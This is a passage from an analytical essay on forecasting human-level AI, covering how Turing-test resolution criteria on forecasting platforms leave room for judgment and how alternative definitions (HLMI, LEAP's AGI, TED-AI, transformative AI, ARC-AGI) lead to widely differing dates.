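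Unless resolved sooner, Anthony's question is due to stay open until 2200 and Barnett's until 2100. Anthony and two experts he chooses would settle any dispute about his question, but the criteria don't provide for a replacement if he is unavailable. The abandoned AGI series on Manifold shows that a question can lose its author within a few years. Kurzweil and Kapor did provide for their own replacements.

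A Manifold market on which model will first pass the Long Bets version of the test allows "an equivalent test if Longbets no longer exists". This fallback protects traders if Long Bets closes, but the moderators would then have to decide which test is equivalent. If the result is unclear, they can decide by consensus or cancel the market.

### Words that leave room for judgment

For the general AI question, one successful Turing test, "or one that is sufficiently similar", is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider it well designed. Manifold's copy has the full wording. If the judges stopped after an hour and 50 minutes because the audio had failed, the administrators could still accept the result. The same test would be too short for Barnett's question, which requires two hours.

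The looser wording prevents a trivial fault from deciding the question. But a forecaster has to predict the administrators' opinions as well as the progress of AI, with no guidance on whether they would accept 90 minutes or a test without images. "Reliably" is just as vague and could mean passing nine tests out of ten or slightly more than half. A trader on "AGI When?" wondered what percentage the word would mean, and whether the bet's committee might want more evidence than the votes of two out of three judges.

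The committee can change the bet's rules only if Kurzweil or Kapor is unavailable. Otherwise the two men have to agree on any change. In either case, a rule can be changed only if it is inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent of "determining human-level intelligence in a machine". Kurzweil's representative could argue from that intent that judges should ignore signs of superhuman ability, and Kapor's could reply that Turing deliberately chose a test of imitation. The third member would then have the deciding vote.

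Shieber recalls that the first Loebner committee used such discretion to restrict its contest "so as to allow the computers a fighting chance". A committee in 2029 might be tempted to do the opposite and make the test hard enough to be interesting.

A precise limit can also become outdated. The early version of the weakly general question requires a system to have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Leading models have almost certainly seen more, and as one trader on Manifold pointed out, no developer is likely to remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. Read literally, the limit could exclude every leading model, including those that can prove new theorems.

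### Three judges or thirty

A small panel often reaches the wrong verdict even when its judges are fairly accurate. The table gives the chance that a machine fools more than half the judges, assuming each judge decides independently.

| Chance that each judge identifies the machine | Machine fools most of three judges | Machine fools most of thirty judges |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 10% |
| 70% | 22% | 0.6% |
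| 80% | 10% | Less than 0.01% |

The bet has three judges per trial, while Barnett's question and the general AI question set no minimum number. Thirty judges are much better than a few only if they make different mistakes. If they all rely on the same trick and the developer has trained the machine to handle it, the panel is not much better than a single judge.

Adding judges doesn't help a perfect imitation pass if it must fool a majority of them. In a three-party test, it would fool each judge half the time, so it would fail to fool a majority of a 30-judge panel about 57% of the time. A lower pass mark works better with a large panel. If a machine had to fool at least 40 of 100 judges, a perfect imitation would pass about 98% of the time, while a machine with a 30% chance of fooling each judge would pass only about 2% of the time.

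### Do forecasters answer the headline or the fine print?

The weakly general question originally had "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title, although its text described its criteria as "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than the parity exam. The criteria required four tasks, none of which involves doing a job, but someone who read only the title might have imagined a machine that could replace most workers.

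Forum users have argued about this for years. In one exchange, a critic said Metaculus's AGI dates were unreasonably early given the criteria, citing the refusals that give chatbots away and the limit on SAT exams. Another participant thought the questions themselves were bad, because they could resolve well before or well after AGI arrived. He also doubted that forecasters were answering the question as written. The critic replied that reading the criteria was the whole point of a forecasting site. Another user suspected that Metaculus regulars were used to noticing where a question's wording departs from its intent.

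Some evidence favours the sceptics. By October 2025, users of the site had voted on factors that might affect the date in Anthony's question. The top factor, as on the general AI question, was a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27 votes. A joke about an AI studying at an arts university in Vienna came second with 22. None of the five listed factors mentioned the SAT, the Atari game or the Loebner Prize. Experienced traders also miss details. Daniel Reeves had already bet heavily on Manifold that AGI would come after 2025 when somebody asked what would happen if it came after the last year listed. He admitted that he hadn't thought of that and was nervous about losing everything.

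The forecasts give some evidence that forecasters do consider the resolution criteria and not only the titles. Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and in October 2025 the median was 32.8. Added to the median of October 2027 for weak AGI, that puts superintelligence in July 2030, three years before the median for *general* AI. This order contradicts the questions' titles, but it makes sense if forecasters remember that the general system must assemble a model car and that a superintelligence might have no robotic body. Metaculus's 2026 figures have the same order, with superintelligence in January 2030 and general AI that November.

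Adding medians is crude, and far fewer people had answered the superintelligence question, so the mismatch may only reflect different groups of forecasters. Still, if everyone were going by the headlines, the dates should come in the opposite order. Some forecasters probably read the criteria closely and others don't, and a community median mixes their answers.

### Why the dates moved later while AI advanced

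Between summer 2025 and March 2026, the median on Anthony's question moved from 19 April 2027 to April 2028, even though AI improved. The question's fine print might explain the change.

But the passage of time alone could have moved the median that far. In summer 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance of an announcement before 9 January 2026. When that date passed without one, a forecaster who had learned nothing else should have removed that 25% and scaled up the rest. The new median would then be the old 62.5% point (25% plus half of the remaining 75%). The old forecast had its 75% point in June 2030, so its 62.5% point was probably in the second half of 2028. The actual median in March was slightly earlier, which suggests that forecasters had become a little more optimistic, if anything.

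AI progress gives forecasters a reason to bring their AGI dates forward only if it is faster than they expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in a survey were mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. People who had expected that year's progress had no reason to change their dates because of it. However, the survey's respondents were a different group from Metaculus's forecasters, and predicting a benchmark score a year ahead is much easier than predicting when AGI will arrive.

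Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, before the end of the year, and it did. Surprises like this could explain why both Metaculus medians moved back to earlier dates later that year, but not why they had previously moved to later ones. The detailed resolution criteria probably do more to explain why the medians are so late, given what AI can already do, than why they moved later.

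### The defence of a precise but flawed question

Defenders can fairly reply that almost any objective criterion will fail to match its intent in some cases, and that a vague question has the same problems but makes them harder to see. Two people who disagree about Barnett's question can at least discover that one of them expects a machine to pass by 2028 and the other expects nobody to hold the test, whereas they may argue about "human-level AI" for years without finding out why they disagree. A written definition is also easier to improve, and Barnett improved his when he replaced an earlier one.

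Administrators can resolve a flawed question by following its intent. Samotsvety told its forecasters to apply its definition in spirit, so that odd cases wouldn't distort their answers. That is easier for a small group publishing its own views than for a platform that scores hundreds of strangers. Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are full of attempts at "gaming resolution criteria", and discretion gives people one more thing to game. Following the intent works well for a broken microphone or a test ten minutes too short, but badly when the participants disagree about what the intent was, as Kurzweil's and Kapor's representatives easily could.

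### How to write better questions

Funding a test on a fixed date every year would remove most of the uncertainty about when anyone will hold one. A system would then take the test within a year of becoming able to pass it, if somebody entered it. If the organisers published the failures too, an annual test would also show how close programs were getting. The Loebner post gives the loss of this information as one reason to regret the end of that contest.

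Making a question conditional on a test is easier, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will run the test. Metaculus' *Will a 'Turing Test' for plant-based meat be passed* (2021) applied only "if such a test is conducted by April 2023". Its 162 forecasters put the chance of a pass at 55%, and Metaculus annulled the question.

A panel could instead decide each year whether any existing system *could* pass. The creator of the "weak AGI" market on Manifold tried something similar without a named panel. He said he would resolve it to yes if he thought a system qualified and most industry experts agreed, even if nobody had run the Loebner test. He expected AI to qualify, but he had bet on no because he doubted that the experts would admit it. A better version would name the panel members and their replacements in advance, bar them from betting, and let them question the systems directly. It would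 also set the minimum probability of passing that counts as "could pass", since one member might vote yes at 51% and another only at 95%.

Critics of broad AGI questions have also asked for separate forecasts of language, robotics and other abilities. For the general AI question, that would mean a forecast for each of the four conditions and another for a single system that meets them all. The combined question would still be necessary, because four specialised programs could each meet one condition without any of them being general. When its median moved by two years, as it did between spring and July 2026, forecasters could check whether the date for the Turing test had moved or only the date for the model car condition.

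## Other definitions of human-level AI in forecasts

Most forecasts of human-level AI don't involve a Turing test. Forecasters have instead defined human-level AI by the work machines can do, its effect on the economy, or scores on specially designed tests. Their dates range from 2027 to 2116.

### Every task or every occupation

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 about two versions of human-level AI, which produced forecasts of 2047 and 2116. The first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labour, arrives when the same is true of every occupation. For both, respondents had to consider "feasibility, not adoption" and ignore work such as jury service, where being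 human is an advantage.

The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116. *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* lists similar gaps in earlier rounds, of 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and full automation shouldn't come later than HLMI. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, originally meant "task" to include whole occupations and expected HLMI to come slightly later than full automation.

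The respondents got one question or the other at random, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain the gap in their answers. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but suggest several. They asked only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first had to estimate when four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. Respondents may also have thought more about physical work when the question was about occupations, or, despite the instructions, included the time employers would take to adopt the machines.

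Physical work seems like a weak explanation, because the most common answers for the last occupation were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. A more plausible explanation is that respondents had to think of a hard case, whereas people can easily agree that machines will do "every task" without picturing a specific one.

The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the others gave the chance of it arriving within set numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The first group's 50% point was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Grace and colleagues gave both groups equal weight, without knowing which was more accurate. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Adamczewski adds that fitting a curve to each person's answers and then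 combining the curves takes further judgment.

A survey that only collects opinions can leave "every task" undefined, but to settle a bet on HLMI, someone would have to establish that there were no exceptions left. A single job such as wiring a house, which respondents expected machines to be able to do in another 17 years, could delay settlement long after machines had taken over most office work.

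The forecast is also out of date. The respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but it took three. Grace ran another round in 2024, whose results were listed as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey.

### Beating professionals within a budget

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, now regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group that includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Panelists take the surveys fairly seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

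In April and May 2026 the panel forecast AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee" on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how well people performed in 2025.
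- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the announcement describes this as beating "top human performance", but someone at the 90th percentile is better than only nine in ten colleagues. The cost limit is fairly generous too. If a tax adviser costs $60 an hour, the AI can cost up to $300 for an hour's work, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper than people. The Turing test has no cost limit, so a machine that cost a million dollars per conversation could pass.

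The event occurs when more than half the panelists agree that AGI exists, so each panelist is predicting the others' opinions. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the others will take five years to acknowledge it should answer 2040.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. Quoting 2050 as the panel's AGI date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that there will be no such agreement this century. Including that chance moves the median to about 2057, when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50).

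The panel's short-range forecasts are a reason for some caution about such late dates. METR, which tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

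### Replacing the AI researchers first

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, largely avoids the term AGI and predicts a series of narrower milestones. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and the group's later updates define them by what would happen if the system existed today:

- With an Automated Coder, the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
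- With a Superhuman AI Researcher, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

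A superintelligence comes later still and exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

Of these definitions, TED-AI is the closest to human-level AI. It resembles LEAP's AGI, though neither standard is stricter in every respect. TED-AI can fail completely at one remote job in twenty, while LEAP's system must be able to do nine-tenths of the tasks in every occupation. Both definitions measure AI against current work, a fixed standard that a Turing test lacks.

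*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. It put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, depending on the author. The main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Daniel Kokotajlo, the author with the earliest dates, had put the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November below 4% in his model.

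Outsiders would find these milestones hard to check. A company can't easily find out how it would do without its human researchers unless it stops using them, and only the company would see the result. Even estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites an average speed-up of 4x reported by Anthropic's employees in April, and a METR study that found 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

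### Waiting for the economy to change

Forecasters define transformative AI by its effects, which avoids the problem of comparing abilities. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report defined it as AI with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

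Other researchers have measured AI by the share of paid work it could do. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought AI could already automate 21.5% of the tasks people were paid for, and gave a 50% chance that it could automate 90% within 25 years and the same chance that it could automate 99% within 50 years. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% therefore moves the forecast date from 2043 to 2068.

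In LEAP's more recent forecasts of AI's impact, panelists used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is a "technology of the century" at level 8, agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. Yet their AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25). The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second is based on a median, but some of the panelists apparently expect AI to transform society before most of them would agree to call it AGI.

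A developer would find it hard to fake an industrial revolution, but economists would recognise one only from years of statistics and could still argue about how much of the growth was due to AI. Revenue is quicker to measure. The AI Futures Project calculated that if the leading AI companies' revenue, about $20 billion a year in late 2025, kept growing 4.1-fold each year, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gave this extrapolation limited weight because every earlier boom has levelled off and nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI.

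### Cognitive tests and unfamiliar games

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), MMLU creator Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. They divide human intelligence into abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from people's results on many kinds of mental test. They give AI systems versions of those tests and combine the results into a score from 0 to 100%, with AGI at 100%. They don't forecast when AI will reach that score.

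*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the profiles of the 2024–2025 systems as jagged, with high scores for knowledge and serious deficits elsewhere, especially in storing long-term memories. A two-hour Turing test could easily miss that memory deficit. But the definition's tests don't cover acting independently, and the definition leaves open whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it at every step.

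Psychologists validated these tests on people, and people who do well on one kind of mental puzzle usually do well on others. This may not be true of a machine trained on thousands of similar puzzles. François Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks address this problem by using tasks unfamiliar to everyone. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the design principle as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to another. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules and goal the player has to discover by trying things. The scoring, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), compares the number of actions a system takes to complete each level with a human baseline, so a system that finishes every game through long trial and error scores poorly.

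The human advantage soon disappeared. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best models scored 3% in May 2025, too little to distinguish from noise. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

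Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%, and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The adaptation raised Astra's score by almost 30 points, much as a persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in the five-minute Turing test.

A high score on ARC-AGI is good evidence that a system can learn a small unfamiliar game, but the benchmark's makers never offered it as proof of human-level intelligence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that how hard a puzzle is for people doesn't predict how hard it is for AI, so a machine that solves the puzzles people find easy may still fail at other tasks they find easy.

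### The alternatives beside a strong Turing test

The forecasts in the table differ in age as well as in definition.

| Definition | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test | Metaculus community, autumn 2025 | Median 10 May 2029 |
| HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
| Full automation of labour: every occupation | AI researchers in the same survey | 50% by 2116 |
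| AGI on LEAP's definition | Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| TED-AI: 95% of US remote jobs | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Transformative AI: Industrial Revolution-sized impact | Cotra, 2020 | Median 2050 |
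| AI able to automate 90% or 99% of paid tasks | Conference attendees surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 50% by 2043 or 2068 |
| Hendrycks' definition: a well-educated adult's abilities | None | A score, with AGI at 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games | None | 70.3% and 79% on the standard setup, November 2026 |

Of these standards, only the Turing test requires a machine to pass as a person. A system could meet LEAP's definition even if it told people it was an AI. HLMI and full automation cover physical work, which neither LEAP's AGI nor TED-AI requires.

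The judges in a Turing test don't know which participant is the machine, so a company's reputation can't influence them directly. But LEAP's panelists will know which product they are voting on, and will have read advertisements for it and complaints about it. No one is responsible for declaring that HLMI or TED-AI has arrived. Anyone with access to a benchmark's tasks can rerun it, but whoever wrote it has already decided what counts as intelligence.

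Developers could improve their chances in a Turing test by training a model to imitate people, or by entering it repeatedly until it passed. They can raise a benchmark score by training the model on similar tasks or adjusting the software around it. Several months of work would be harder to fake, although a company could choose convenient jobs for its demonstration and leave out the hours its staff spent correcting mistakes. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate when AI can do people's jobs, even when they use realistic tasks that experts helped to write, as OpenAI's GDPval does.

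The definitions also differ in how much warning they would give of AI's effects. A Superhuman AI Researcher would probably come before most of the economic effects, since its first use would be inside an AI company. TED-AI and HLMI require only that machines could do the work, and employers might take years to adopt them. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale at a limited price, which puts it closer to actual use, and transformative AI can't arrive before its effects. A recorded pass of a strong Turing test could fall anywhere in this order, depending partly on when someone organises the test. Major scientific results have already come before any such pass, as OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows.

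### How much of the disagreement comes from the definitions

The wording of a question alone can change the forecast date by decades. Grace and colleagues put their two questions to random samples of the same group of researchers, and the answers were 69 years apart. The 2018 conference attendees gave a date 25 years later when the threshold rose from 90% to 99% of tasks.

Individual forecasters' records can mislead in the same way. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI as about 2070 in 2018, 2027 in 2022 and the end of 2030 in January 2026. The earliest figure is a guess based on his forecast for Metaculus's parity exam, which he had interpreted as something like TED-AI, even though a system might pass the exam before reaching that level. Other figures come from forecasts of HLMI, a "point of no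 return" and the automation of 99% of remote jobs.

People forecasting nearly the same thing still disagree widely. Participants in a survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, 17 years earlier than the researchers' date for HLMI. The survey's definition leaves out physical work and the cost requirement, but that probably explains only part of the difference.

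LEAP's AGI and TED-AI are even more similar, since both are about automating nearly all non-physical work. LEAP's experts implied about a 20% chance by 2039, while the AI Futures Project gave at least 35% before 2028. Waiting for a commercial launch and a panel vote might push LEAP's date back a few years, but hardly more than a decade. LEAP's experts also answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, which may explain some of the gap. The rest must reflect different beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

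Forecasts can differ less when they use exactly the same definition. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland forecast the Automated Coder with the same basic model, and their medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. They disagreed far more about how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland's date for a 90% chance was October 2070.

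Some of this comes from uncertain measurements. In the simplest version of their model, AI's speed-up of coding, minus one, doubles at a steady rate until coders work 20 times as fast as they would without AI. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the present speed-up were 1.2, the top of METR's range, the date would be about a year later, and if it were 4, as Anthropic's employees reported, the date would be September 2027.

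New evidence can make such forecasts converge. After METR's report, Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, close to Kokotajlo's. Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, still put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*, "but not so far under".

Agreement about the near future doesn't settle the longer-range dispute. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate about AI's progress in 2025 as those who expected it later. Forecasters can also disagree when the criterion is clear. In a 2025 LEAP survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave AI about an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only about 30%, though all of them knew what would count as a solution.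 AI solved one of the problems in 2026.
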